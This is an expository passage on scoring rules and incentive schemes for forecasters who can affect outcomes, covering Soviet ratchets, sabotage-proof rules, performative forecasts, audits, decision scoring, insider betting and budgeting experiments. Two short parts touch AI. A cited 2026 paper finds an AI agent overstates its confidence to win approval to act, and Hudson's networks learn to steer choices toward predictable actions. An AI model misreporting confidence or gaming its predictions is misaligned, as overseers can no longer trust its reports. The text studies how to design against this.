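A planner can weaken the link between an enterprise's output and its target by using other enterprises' results. Suppose ten similar enterprises share one target, and each year the target moves halfway toward their average output. An extra unit from one enterprise raises the average by only a tenth of a unit, so the enterprise keeps about 92% of the bonus for that unit. IESE Insight, a business-school publication, similarly recommends using company averages when an employee's gains came from exceptional effort.

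But if all ten produce an extra unit, each keeps only a sixth of the bonus, so they have a reason to agree to hold back. The mines also have to be comparable. A mine with poor ore will miss a target that suits its neighbours, and a planner who adjusts the target for the ore may have to rely on the mine's own account of it.

Another remedy is to move managers before the higher targets arrive. *Job transfers and incentives in complex organizations* suggests this may explain regular transfers in Soviet enterprises and the US military, which otherwise seem wasteful because people lose job-specific skills. In Weitzman's model, a manager with a one-in-three chance of transfer each year would keep about 57% of the bonus instead of 17%. Transfers work best when the hidden information is about the job. If it is about the manager's own ability, a good record may bring harder targets in the next post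 too. A manager who expects to leave soon also has less reason to maintain the machines.

Competition can make people want to show their ability instead of hiding it. An employer who cuts a strong worker's pay may lose that worker to a rival, and where jobs are scarce, a strong worker who holds back may lose the job to someone else. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found in a model and in laboratory experiments that competition nearly eliminates the ratchet effect, whether market conditions favour firms or workers. Roland and Sekkat, in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, argue that a sizeable private sector can make a government's promises to its own managers credible, because the managers could leave for private firms. Competition helps much less when there is only one principal, as with an electricity network that can't take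 its good record to a rival regulator.

### How hidden performance spoils the record

A reporter can hide how much it is able to produce by forecasting low, producing less, or both. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes both in company budgeting, where people lie while the budget is being set and then manipulate the results. A low forecast alone leads to bad plans. Producing less also loses output, and it makes the low forecast look accurate.

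Suppose an enterprise that can produce 100 units forecasts 80. If it then produces 100, the planner sees that the forecast was 20 units too low, and after a few such years could add 20 to each new forecast. If the enterprise produces 82 instead, the forecast appears to be only 2 units too low, and more years of such data would make the planner more confident in the wrong correction. Because the planner uses past errors to correct new forecasts, the enterprise has a reason to keep those errors small by holding its output near the forecast.

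Results can mislead in the same way when a target is too high. Weitzman notes that an enterprise facing an overambitious target may be tempted to miss it by a wide margin, since a narrow miss would lower the next target less. The planner would then see strong evidence that the target was unrealistic, even if the enterprise could have come close to meeting it.

To check such forecasts, a planner needs evidence that is hard for the enterprise to influence, such as an inspection of its machinery or the output of similar enterprises. A sudden improvement when there is no later target to protect also suggests that the enterprise had been holding back. In the two-year example, the strong enterprises that pooled at 40 units in the first year deliver 100 in the second, but by then the planner has lost the extra output they could have produced in the first.

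## Theory: scoring rules for forecasters who can act on the outcome

Under the three-rate Soviet bonus, an enterprise earns more that year by producing more, whatever target it has announced. Brier's rule lacks this safeguard, so the project lead in the earlier example could gain 0.24 by blocking a June release and forecasting 0%. A designer can build the safeguard into a scoring rule, but the cost rises with the number of people who report.

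### Rules that never reward sabotage

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worked out which proper scoring rules have this safeguard and so are principal-aligned. They worried that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen might encourage terrorism, and that a company's market on its own product release might encourage sabotage.

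For a yes-or-no event, the condition follows from the general form of a proper rule. Let G(q) be the expected payment to an honest reporter who believes that the chance of the event is q. A reporter who states p receives

G(p) + (x − p)G′(p),

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The event therefore changes the payment by G′(p), the slope of the curve at the stated forecast. If the principal wants the event to happen, the slope must never be negative.

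Brier's payment of 1 − (x − p)² fails this test because its curve, 1 − q + q², slopes downwards below 50%. A reporter who has forecast 20% earns 0.96 if the product misses June and 0.36 if it ships. The company can fix this by adding a bonus of 1 for a June release. The bonus does not depend on the forecast, so honesty still pays best, and the slope of the curve becomes 2q. A lead who believes the chance is 60% now expects 1.36 from working normally and reporting honestly, but only 1 from blocking the release and reporting 0%.

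A smaller bonus would deter sabotage for only some forecasts. With a bonus of 0.5, a lead who believes the chance is 20% expects 0.94 from honest work but would still do slightly better by making the product late.

Shi and colleagues also extend the analysis to cases where the principal's preferences are uncertain or the reporters can take only certain actions. In all of this work, as *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out, the principal only observes what happens and pays. But if a director might cancel the product after a pessimistic forecast, the lead has another reason to distort the report, and the bonus does not address it.

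### Why the cost grows with the number of reporters

A company can usually get a whole team's knowledge cheaply. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) describes the market scoring rule that Hanson proposed in 2002. People report one after another, and each receives the score of their own report minus the score of the previous one. The intermediate scores cancel in the total, so the company owes only the final score minus the opening score. If the opening forecast is 80% and the company uses Brier's payment, the total is at most 0.64, however many people report.

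Now suppose that any member of the team could delay the release. An engineer who lowers the forecast from 80% to 60% receives 0.28 if the product is late and loses 0.12 if it ships on time, so she is 0.40 better off if it is late. If she lowers the forecast to 0%, she is 1.60 better off if it is late. The company has to promise her a bonus of 1.60 for a June release to remove her incentive to delay it, whatever forecast she reports.

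The company has to promise the same bonus to everyone who reports when the forecast is at 80%. It can't reserve the bonus for people who lower the forecast, because that would reward them for lowering it. Ten engineers also can't share a single bonus, because each decides alone whether to leave a bug in place, and a tenth of the bonus would not outweigh what that engineer could win. If all ten repeat the 80% forecast and the product ships, the company pays 16 for no new information, or 160 if there are a hundred engineers.

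Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism with n reporters costs the principal a multiple of what an unprotected one would, and the multiple grows in proportion to n. They find a similar overpayment in their extended model. The company could try to recover the money by lowering salaries, but its staff would then bear the risk of a delay that most of them did nothing to cause.

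The bonus is unnecessary for an engineer who would already lose more than 1.60 in pay or reputation from a missed release, and so has no reason to cause one. Di and colleagues reach a related conclusion in a model of two employees who trade in a market on their own project and choose in each round whether to work hard. If hard work leaves them better off, apart from any market earnings, by an amount within a certain range, both work hard and report honestly. If it leaves them worse off, again within a range, neither works hard, as would happen without the market, but both still report honestly. If it leaves them neither better nor worse off, the market can determine whether they work hard, and both may slack off and misreport.

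This is encouraging for companies that already manage their staff well. But the model has only two traders and at most four rounds, and it assumes the employer rewards effort immediately after each round. An employer who could observe effort that closely would have much less of a hidden-action problem.

### Predicting your own completion time

Bacon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a task's completion time instead of a yes-or-no event. Using a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, they show that every differentiable scoring rule under which people do best to report their average expectation has the form

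S = f(x) + G(r) + (x − r)G′(r),

where x is the actual completion time, r is the report and G is a convex curve. The part with G rewards accuracy, in the same way as the payments that Osband and Reichelstein designed for enterprises. The part f(x) depends only on when the task is finished. The worker can't change it by reporting differently, so the company can use it to reward speed without disturbing the forecast.

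Finishing slightly later changes the score at a rate of f′(x) + G′(r). If the company wants the task done sooner, this must never be positive:

f′(x) + G′(r) ≤ 0 for every possible x and r.

Suppose a task can take from 0 to 10 months. A worker reports 6 months, then discovers that 4 would be enough. The company could use the squared penalty, −(x − r)², or the rule −20x + 2xr − r².

| Actual time after a report of 6 months | Score under −(x − r)² | Score under −20x + 2xr − r² |
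|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −4 | −68 |
| 5 months | −1 | −76 |
| 6 months | 0 | −84 |
| 8 months | −4 | −100 |

Under the squared penalty, the worker does best to wait until month 6. Under the other rule each month of delay costs 8 points, so the worker finishes in 4. Both rules use the same curve, G(r) = r², and punish a wrong forecast equally. A worker who had reported 4 and finished in 4 would have scored −64 under the second rule, 4 points more than after reporting 6, and the squared penalty for being two months out is also 4. The rules differ only in f(x), which is −x² in the first and −20x in the second. (The scores are negative because neither rule includes a fixed payment. The company could add 200 points to every score without affecting anyone's incentives.)

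Bacon and colleagues give a general way to find a suitable f. The company picks a convex curve, finds its steepest slope over the relevant range, and charges at least that much for each unit of time. The slope of r² is 2r, which reaches 20 at ten months, so the company charges 20 points a month.

That penalty shrinks as the reported time increases. Each month of delay lowers the worker's score by 16 points after a report of 2 months, by 2 points after a report of 9, and not at all after a report of 10. This is only just enough for the worker Bacon and colleagues have in mind, who doesn't mind working at full speed and slows down only if the score rewards it.

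A worker who benefits from going slowly could exploit the weak incentive at the top of the scale. Suppose that the task needs 4 months and that each extra month is worth 7 points to the worker, who can use the time for something else. Reporting 4 and taking 4 scores −64, while reporting 10 and taking 10 scores −100. The worker loses 36 points but gains six months worth 42, and the company gets an accurate forecast of a task that took more than twice as long as necessary. If the company deducted 30 points a month instead of 20, the same delay would lower the worker's score by 96 points. To set the deduction, the company therefore needs some idea of how much its staff value extra time.

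### When the worker and the manager can collude

In many companies the worker knows most about the task, but a manager reports the completion date. Bacon and colleagues therefore look for a pair of scores under which the worker tells the manager everything and works at full speed, the manager reports the average time under best effort, and the two can't gain by conspiring.

The worker won't share information that brings the predicted date forward if a later prediction brings a higher score. That was the weakness of the pay scheme in which a worker earned twice the predicted time minus the actual time. So the worker's score, like the manager's, has to reward an accurate prediction, which means that both must have the general form above, each with its own f and G. The worker's score must also never rise with delay. The last condition, which deals with collusion, is that the sum of the two scores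 must never rise with delay either:

f′(x) + G′(r) for the worker, plus f′(x) + G′(r) for the manager, must be no more than 0.

A company can violate this condition with two scoring rules that each look sensible. Suppose it pays the worker by the rule −20x + 2xr − r² and the manager by the squared penalty. The manager predicts 9 months, but the work goes well and the worker could finish in 5.

| Actual time after a prediction of 9 months | Worker | Manager | Total |
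|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | −91 | −16 | −107 |
| 8 months | −97 | −1 | −98 |

Left alone, the worker would finish in 5 months. But if the worker waits until month 8, the worker loses only 6 points and the manager gains 15, so the manager can offer a favour worth 10 points, perhaps a better assignment next time, and both gain. The company can prevent this by scoring the manager under the worker's rule, or by deducting 40 points a month from the worker's score. The condition lets the manager's score reward some delay, as long as the worker always loses at least as much as the manager gains.

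Bacon and colleagues note that they could have derived their result by extending Shi and colleagues' result to continuous outcomes and choosing a suitable objective for the principal.

They also let the worker split a task into parts and predict each one separately. Workers in their model are more inclined to do this when the parts' completion times are positively correlated than when they are independent. If the first part of a program takes longer than expected, the worker learns that the second probably will too, and can make a better forecast for it. The company then gets updated forecasts as the work proceeds.

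### Why no rule is neutral

No strictly proper rule can pay for information and also leave the reporter with no interest in the outcome, though a principal might prefer such a rule. The worker would be indifferent about the completion date only if f′(x) + G′(r) were zero for every date and every report. Since f′(x) does not depend on the report, G′(r) would have to be the same for all reports, which would make G a straight line. But then G(r) + (x − r)G′(r) would have the same value whatever the worker reported, and the worker would gain nothing by reporting honestly.

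To get someone who expects to take 9 months to report 9 instead of 4, the company has to make a late finish relatively more profitable after a report of 9 than after a report of 4. A reward for accuracy is in effect a bet on the outcome, and the report determines the bet. Under Brier's rule, every forecast except 50% gives the reporter a stake in what happens.

Shrinking the payments doesn't help either. If the company divides Brier's payment by ten, the gain from blocking the June release falls from 0.24 to 0.024, but the expected loss from reporting 90% when the true belief is 60% also falls, from 0.09 to 0.009. Small payments are safe when acting on the outcome takes real effort, but they also give the reporter little reason to think hard about the answer.

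The principal therefore has to decide which direction of influence to reward. This is easy for most deadlines, but harder for a company that has rented a warehouse from month 6 and wants the product neither early nor late. It could use the score −20|x − 6| + 2xr − r², which rises as the finish gets closer to month 6 from either side, whatever the report. But if the company dislikes two months early exactly as much as two months late, the score can't treat them equally. After a report of 9, finishing in month 4 scores −49 and finishing in month 8 scores 23.

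Some schemes can reward higher results over part of the range and lower results elsewhere. *Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand* considers a firm that needs to know both the average and the uncertainty of sales to decide how much stock to hold. The firm knows what types of salesperson exist, but not which type it has hired. If the types differ in how precise their forecasts are, the firm can get each one to reveal their type and make the effort it wants, without paying more than is needed to keep them. But pay may fall as sales rise over part of the range, so a salesperson who could see the running total might delay an order until the next period. The paper rules this out by assuming that salespeople learn their sales only after they finish working, and acknowledges that pay that never falls as sales rise may be best if they can see results earlier. Pay of this kind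 can also secure honest reports when salespeople are equally productive and differ only in forecasting ability.

### Markets whose traders can act

In an ordinary prediction market, nobody designs the payments for each trader. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and each trader's holding determines which outcome they want. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, employees bet on their own project and can help or hinder it. Each employee increases their effort to do so until its marginal cost equals the gap between their own belief and the market price, divided by their risk aversion. An employee who agrees with the price holds no bet and leaves the project alone, so only those who disagree with the price manipulate the outcome.

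Suppose an optimist puts the chance of success at 40% and an equally cautious pessimist puts it at 10%. The market price is about 21%, which is further from the optimist's estimate than from the pessimist's. The optimist's efforts also have more effect. A push that raises the odds of success by a tenth lifts a 40% chance to about 42.3%, while an equally strong push in the other direction lowers a 10% chance only to about 9.2%. The market therefore makes this project more likely to succeed.

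Ottaviani and Sørensen find that this net push never completely outweighs the traders' private evidence, so the price remains informative. In their model, the price can even be read as a probability that accounts for the manipulation. They expect this reading to fail under other assumptions about how traders respond to risk. An executive then could not tell how much of a price reflects the project's prospects and how much reflects the bets.

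The balance is different when one group decides the outcome outright. Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* studies markets in which the people who determine the result can trade on it, though some may not. One example is a market on how students will rate their teacher. According to Di and colleagues' summary of the model, people who do not trade vote sincerely, while those who do may vote to suit their earlier forecasts. Voting one way is no harder than voting the other, so even a small bet can change a vote. Huang and Shoham proposed limiting how much each person can trade, but Di and colleagues object that the limit may also stop people from revealing all they know.

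The Coinbase earnings call of October 2025 came close to the case where changing the outcome takes no effort. According to Coinbase's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Brian Armstrong, the chief executive, said while answering the last question that he had been distracted because he "was tracking the prediction market" about the call. He then read out the words that people had bet on, "to make sure we get those in before the end of the call". The market therefore led him to change the outcome, whether or not he had money on it. Models that assume traders act only to win their bets leave out people who act because the market amuses them.

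### Bets by staff at AI companies

Employees of AI companies can bet on their employers' plans in public markets. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so it is not public whether they concerned a product release.

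Other trades suggest that someone knew release dates in advance. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions on OpenAI events, including launches, as suspicious. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes 13 new accounts that together bet $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's browser within 40 hours of its unveiling. The timing does not show whether the traders were employees.

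The best-documented case involves Google, but not an AI release. In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Prosecutors allege that he used confidential company data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reported that the bets concerned Google's annual ranking of search trends. He allegedly first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would come top, then placed new bets when internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

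These cases involve using secret knowledge, not changing the outcome. If the allegations are true, Spagnuolo revised his forecast as the evidence changed, which is what a market designer wants from an informed trader. Gizmodo notes that prediction markets have courted insiders on the grounds that their bets provide a useful signal. ABC News reported in *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) that the platforms were trying to restrain such trading by June 2026.

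A principal who wants a good forecast loses a lot of information by banning all insiders from betting. An analyst who can see search data has little power over what millions of people search for, so their bet would mostly make the price more accurate. An engineer on a launch team, however, may know the planned date and also be able to delay the launch by a week. If the market price implies a 90% chance of an on-time launch, a contract that pays $1 for a delay costs about 10 cents, so the engineer could turn $1,000 into about $10,000 by causing a delay.

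## Theory: forecasts that change the outcome because someone acts on them

A forecast is performative if it changes what happens because people believe it or act on it. Some forecasters can influence the outcome only in this way. Rewarding them for accuracy gives them a reason to announce whatever forecast makes the outcome easier to predict, even if that forecast is wrong.

### Forecasts that stay true once published

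A forecast of this kind is honest if the forecaster still believes it after publishing it. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a *fixed point*. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p that a chain of shops will go bankrupt. The higher p is, the more suppliers demand cash in advance, so the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0% produces a 20% chance of bankruptcy, and a forecast of 100% produces a 70% chance. Only a forecast of 40% matches the probability it produces, so it is the only honest one.

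However, another forecast pays better. If the newspaper's penalty is (x − p)², where x is 1 if the chain goes bankrupt and 0 if it survives, its expected penalty is

(0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.5p)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The honest forecast of 40% has an average penalty of 0.24, while a forecast of 0% has an average penalty of 0.20. By announcing 0%, the newspaper adds 0.04 to the part of the penalty that comes from its own error, but removes 0.08 from the part that comes from the uncertainty of the outcome.

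Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a public forecast can influence an event and still match it. This kind of proof works only if people respond smoothly, meaning that a small change in the forecast changes its effect only slightly.

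In an example from Hudson, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast up to 70% leaves their risk at 90%, and any higher forecast cuts it to 20%, so no forecast is right. The forecaster is paid most for predicting exactly 70%, which is as close to 90% as a forecast can get without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

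Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always learn from data to make calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But calibrated forecasts can still be bad. The hospital's forecaster could announce 70% for five patients in seven and slightly above 70% for the others. 90% of the first group and 20% of the second would die, which makes 70% overall. The forecaster's record would look excellent, although most of the patients would have gone without care that works.

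### Audits

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) asks whether the threat of an audit could keep such a forecaster honest. The bankruptcy example fits one of Chan's models, in which the true probability moves from its original value (here 40%) towards the forecast. Suppose the chance of failing an audit is the square of the gap between the forecast and 40%, and the fine for failing is c. The forecast that earns the forecaster the most is then 0.4 − 0.05/c, or 0% if that is negative.

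| Fine | Best-paid forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 10 | 39.5% |

No fine brings the forecast to 40%. For a very small lie, the expected fine is smaller than the gain, because the fine depends on the square of the gap while the gain is proportional to the gap. Chan proves that this happens under every strictly proper scoring rule, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

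Chan's second model covers forecasts that make the predicted outcome less likely, as when supporters stay home on election day because a forecast shows their candidate winning easily. Chan counts a forecast as honest if it states the probability before publication. That definition is doubtful here, because if a candidate starts with a 90% chance, publishing 90% lowers the chance to about 64% in this model, and the "honest" forecast misleads its readers.

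Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and keeping the audit. With no bonus for accuracy, the forecaster gains nothing by changing the outcome and does best to minimise the risk of a fine. This works only if auditors can find out what the forecaster believed, perhaps from internal documents. Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one. A flat fee also gives the forecaster little reason to do careful research.

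### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. In the bankruptcy example, each percentage point added to the forecast moves the true probability by half a point, an influence of 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with two outcomes and the squared penalty, the forecast with the best expected score can differ from the probability it produces by at most half the influence. In the example, that limit is 25 points and the actual error is 20. With an influence of 0.1, the limit would be 5 points.

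They also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated responses. The average error was equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. These were toy models, so we can't infer much about real forecasts from the figure, but it shows that large errors can arise without specially chosen examples.

A different scoring rule can reduce the error. Under the general rule from the previous section, G(p) + (x − p)G′(p), the forecast that pays best, unless it is 0% or 100%, misses the true chance by the influence multiplied by G′(p)/G″(p). The error is therefore small if the slope of G is always small compared with the rate at which the slope changes, as it can be with an exponential curve. If G′(p) is e^(50p), the newspaper does best by announcing 42%, which makes the true chance 41%.

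But this rule penalizes some misstatements far more than others. A small misstatement lowers the newspaper's score about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half, so a newspaper would hardly bother to be careful when the chance is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps the error very small has this defect. With three or more outcomes, such as bankruptcy, a takeover and survival, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes.

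If the newspaper makes many similar forecasts, the principal can avoid the problem by scoring them as a group. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the squared gap between the forecast and the true frequency, with a correction for chance. This removes the outcome's uncertainty from the penalty, so the newspaper gains nothing by making the outcome more certain. In the bankruptcy example, the average penalty would be 0.04 for a forecast of 0% and zero for a forecast of 40%. The method needs at least two comparable cases, and in practice many more to keep the payments from being very erratic.

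A forecaster that ignores its own influence can also reach the honest answer. Suppose a computer model first forecasts 0%, and 20% of such chains fail. Its next forecast is 20%, which raises the failure rate to 30%. The forecasts then rise to 30%, then 35%, and gradually approach 40%. A person who understands the forecast's effect has no reason to follow this procedure if another forecast pays better.

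### Forecasts for actions nobody takes

The hospital could avoid the circularity by asking for two *conditional forecasts*, one of the risk with extra care and one of the risk without it. If the forecast affects patients only through the choice of care, the correct answers are 20% and 90%, whatever the forecaster announces.

But the hospital can check only one of the two answers, because each patient either gets the care or doesn't. Under the payment 1 − (x − p)², an honest forecaster expects 0.84, since the hospital gives the care and a 20% risk is fairly uncertain. Suppose the forecaster instead claims that the care would raise the risk to 95%. The hospital then withholds the care, so it never tests that claim. It checks only the honest forecast of 90% without care, for which the forecaster expects 0.91.

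According to Hudson, Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that if the principal always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem with a single forecaster. A regulator that tightens its rules after an alarming forecast has the same problem, because it never sees what would have happened under the old rules.

One solution is to sometimes choose the action at random. If the hospital withheld care from one patient in a hundred, whatever the forecast, and multiplied the payment by 100 in those cases, the forecaster would have as much reason to be honest about the untreated patients as about the treated ones. Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that such a scheme works if every action has some chance of being chosen. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action just because it was chosen at random.

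### Paying for the result of the advice

The principal can instead reward the forecaster for good outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. They show that every payment rule that makes honest advice optimal amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project.

Suppose a firm sells units to its adviser, each of which pays $1 for every $1 million of profit. The first unit costs $1, the second $2, and so on. An adviser who expects the best plan to earn $60 million keeps buying until a unit costs $60. The 60 units cost $1,830 and bring in $3,600 on average, a gain of $1,770. If the adviser instead recommended a plan that would earn $40 million, the gain would be only $780. The firm therefore gets the best plan and learns the expected profit from the number of units sold.

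The firm can learn only the expected profit this way. An adviser would buy the same 60 units whether the plan offered a certain profit of $60 million or an even chance of $120 million or nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any extra reward for describing the risks correctly would, for some beliefs, make the adviser prefer a worse plan with more predictable results. When a firm consults several experts, it must also stop them from betting against the project, since an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

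Boeken and colleagues found that the principal can get a full forecast for the chosen action if it knows that the options differ by some minimum amount. The hospital might pay 1 for each patient who survives, plus half of the usual payment for accuracy. The forecaster then earns 1.22 on average by being honest and 0.56 by lying about the care. If two options were nearly equal, the accuracy bonus could still change which one is chosen, but the principal would lose no more than the bonus.

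These schemes suit a firm that cares about profit. They are harder to use when the principal can't put a number on how good each outcome is, or when harm might appear only years after the expert is paid.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

So far the forecaster has cared only about the payment, but in the earlier example of a mayor who hires a banquet hall if rain looks likely, the forecaster also gets a kickback from the hall's owner if the mayor hires it. Boutilier has the mayor pay the usual score and deduct the value of the kickback whenever she hires the hall. This cancels the kickback, leaving only the reward for accuracy. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as she promises to make the deduction.

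The forecaster may refuse these terms. If the mayor would probably hire the hall anyway, the forecaster can say nothing and keep the kickback. The mayor may have to add a fee as large as the kickback to guarantee a forecast regardless of what the forecaster expects her to do.

She also has to know its value quite precisely. If the kickback is worth between 0.10 and 0.11 and she deducts 0.10, the forecaster may still gain up to 0.01 by lying. Under the quadratic payment, a lie of 10 percentage points reduces the expected payment by 0.01, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 41% could profit by reporting just over 50%. Boutilier points out that the harm is limited, because the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall when the chance is near her threshold.

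*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) finds the same distortion when an AI agent must report its confidence to get permission to act. The more the agent gains from approval relative to the reward for accuracy, the more it overstates its confidence.

### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson gets around Othman and Sandholm's result by using two forecasters with the same information. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's. If the hospital picks a more predictable treatment, both scores rise equally and the difference doesn't change, so neither forecaster gains by steering the choice.

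The hospital also needs a rule for when the two forecasters disagree, such as believing the more favourable forecast for each treatment. Suppose both falsely forecast a 95% risk of death with extra care. Their scores are equal, so neither earns anything. If one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the honest forecaster expects to gain 0.56 from the other. A forecaster who makes a bad treatment look good also loses, because the hospital then tries it. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the hospital takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. Forecasts for the other actions may still be wrong, but forecasters gain nothing by making them wrong. With two forecasters, averaging their forecasts or believing one of them at random also works.

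Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen action became very accurate, but their forecasts across all actions got worse and the principal's gains levelled off. Networks trained on the difference between two scores kept improving both their forecasts across all actions and the principal's gains.

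Without the assumption of shared information, a forecaster can gain by misreporting. Suppose both forecasters know that the standard treatment carries a 20% risk, but only the first knows that a new one carries a 25% risk. The second guesses 50% for the new treatment. If the first honestly reports 25%, the hospital chooses the standard treatment and neither forecaster gains. If the first reports 19%, a hospital that believes the more favourable forecast chooses the new treatment, which is riskier for patients. The first forecaster then gains about 0.06 because 19% is much closer to the true risk than 50%.

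This is a serious limitation for a principal who needs a forecast because the reporter knows more than anyone else. But two engineers on the same team might know nearly the same things, and two copies of one AI model could have identical knowledge. In Hudson's experiments, small differences between two predictions from one network did not lead to dishonesty.

Forecasters with similar knowledge often have similar interests too. They can't take money from the principal by colluding, since one's gain is the other's loss. But if two engineers both want their company to choose a certain plan, they can agree on the same false forecast and lose nothing. Either could gain by breaking the agreement, so it holds only if they value the plan, or each other's goodwill, more than that gain. If they can also influence the outcome directly, each has a reason to make the other's forecast fail.

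### Deciding which outcomes to ask about

Even honest forecasts can mislead if they group outcomes badly. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to replace its software.

| Outcome | Value to the firm | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
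| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.60 against 7.45 for the new. But if an expert reports only that the old software fails 30% of the time and the new one 25%, the firm will choose the new one. Both figures are true, but they don't show that most of the new software's failures are major.

Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single expert to supply the simplest set of outcomes that contains everything relevant to the decision. They solve this by rewarding a second expert for splitting a category in a way that changes the decision, and penalising the first expert when that happens. Here the second expert would separate minor failures from major ones, so the first expert does best to separate them from the start. The method assumes that both experts hold the same beliefs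 and care only about their scores.

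## Laboratory experiments on honest targets and ratchets

The theory so far mostly assumes that reporters lie whenever they would gain from it, and that they can work out when they would. Experimenters can test both assumptions by varying how participants are paid, which shows what causes them to misreport. But the participants are mostly students playing for a few dollars or euros over an hour or two, and each usually decides alone, without the colleagues, bosses and lawyers who shape a company's forecast.

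### Does Weitzman's pay scheme reduce slack?

In a typical budgeting experiment, each participant plays a worker who proposes a production budget and then does a simple task, such as using a key to turn numbers into letters. Under what accounting researchers call slack-inducing pay, the worker gets a salary plus a bonus for each unit above the budget, and so earns most by proposing a budget of zero. Under truth-inducing pay, based on schemes like Weitzman's, the worker does best by proposing a budget close to what they expect to produce.

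Waller (1988), in *Slack in participative budgeting*, switched participants from slack-inducing to truth-inducing pay. According to Stevens's (2002) summary in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, the switch significantly reduced slack only among risk-neutral participants. This fits Weitzman's finding that cautious managers choose lower targets. Truth-inducing pay may therefore do little to reduce slack among cautious staff.

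Also in 1988, Chow, Cooper and Waller varied the pay scheme and whether the superior knew how much the worker could produce. Truth-inducing pay led to less slack only when the superior did not know this. This too fits the theory, since a principal who already knows what a worker can do has little need to pay for the information. But Young found in 1985 that hiding workers' capability from their superior did not significantly change slack. Young's participants reported more social pressure to be truthful when the superior knew their capability, and those who felt more pressure built less slack.

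A principal may also be able to reduce slack by using the budget to allocate resources as well as to judge performance. In the experiment in *Using budgets for performance evaluation*, slack disappeared and effort rose when superiors did both. A worker who wants resources has a reason to propose a high budget, which offsets the wish for an easy target. The two motives need not cancel out elsewhere, though. The enterprise described earlier, for example, exaggerated to win new machinery.

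### How much people lie when lying pays

Even when pay schemes reward people for understating the output they expect, they lie much less than they profitably could. Waller's participants set their budgets at an average of 80% of the output they expected, although a budget of zero would have earned them the most. *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001) similarly found that participants playing managers who reported private information to a company often gave up money to report honestly.

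Stevens suspected that social pressure and inexperience explained some of this honesty. In the earlier budgeting experiments, other participants or the experimenters could see what each person produced, and nobody had more than three rounds to learn how the pay worked. Stevens therefore had 52 accounting students work on computers in private cubicles for five rounds, identified by numbers instead of names. Each round paid $1.35 plus 5 cents for every unit above the student's own budget. A student who could produce 15 units, about the average in the last round, earned $1.35 with an honest budget and $2.10 with a budget of zero. The instructions said the company wanted budgets to match expected output, but students were free to choose any figure.

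Stevens also varied what the experimenter, who played the manager, could see. Afterwards, the students rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they had cared about appearing to set appropriate budgets and how strongly they agreed that a very low budget would have been unethical.

| What the manager saw | Average slack in the last round, as a share of expected output | Concern for reputation | Ethical concern |
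|---|---|---|---|
| The budget and past output | 36% | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| The budget only | 26% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Neither | 60% | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Students in complete privacy still gave up 40% of the available gain on average. Their concern for reputation was lower than in the other groups, but their ethical concern was about the same, so some of the honesty seems not to depend on being watched. Watching people more closely did not steadily reduce slack. Slack was somewhat higher when the manager saw past output as well as the budget, though the difference was not statistically significant.

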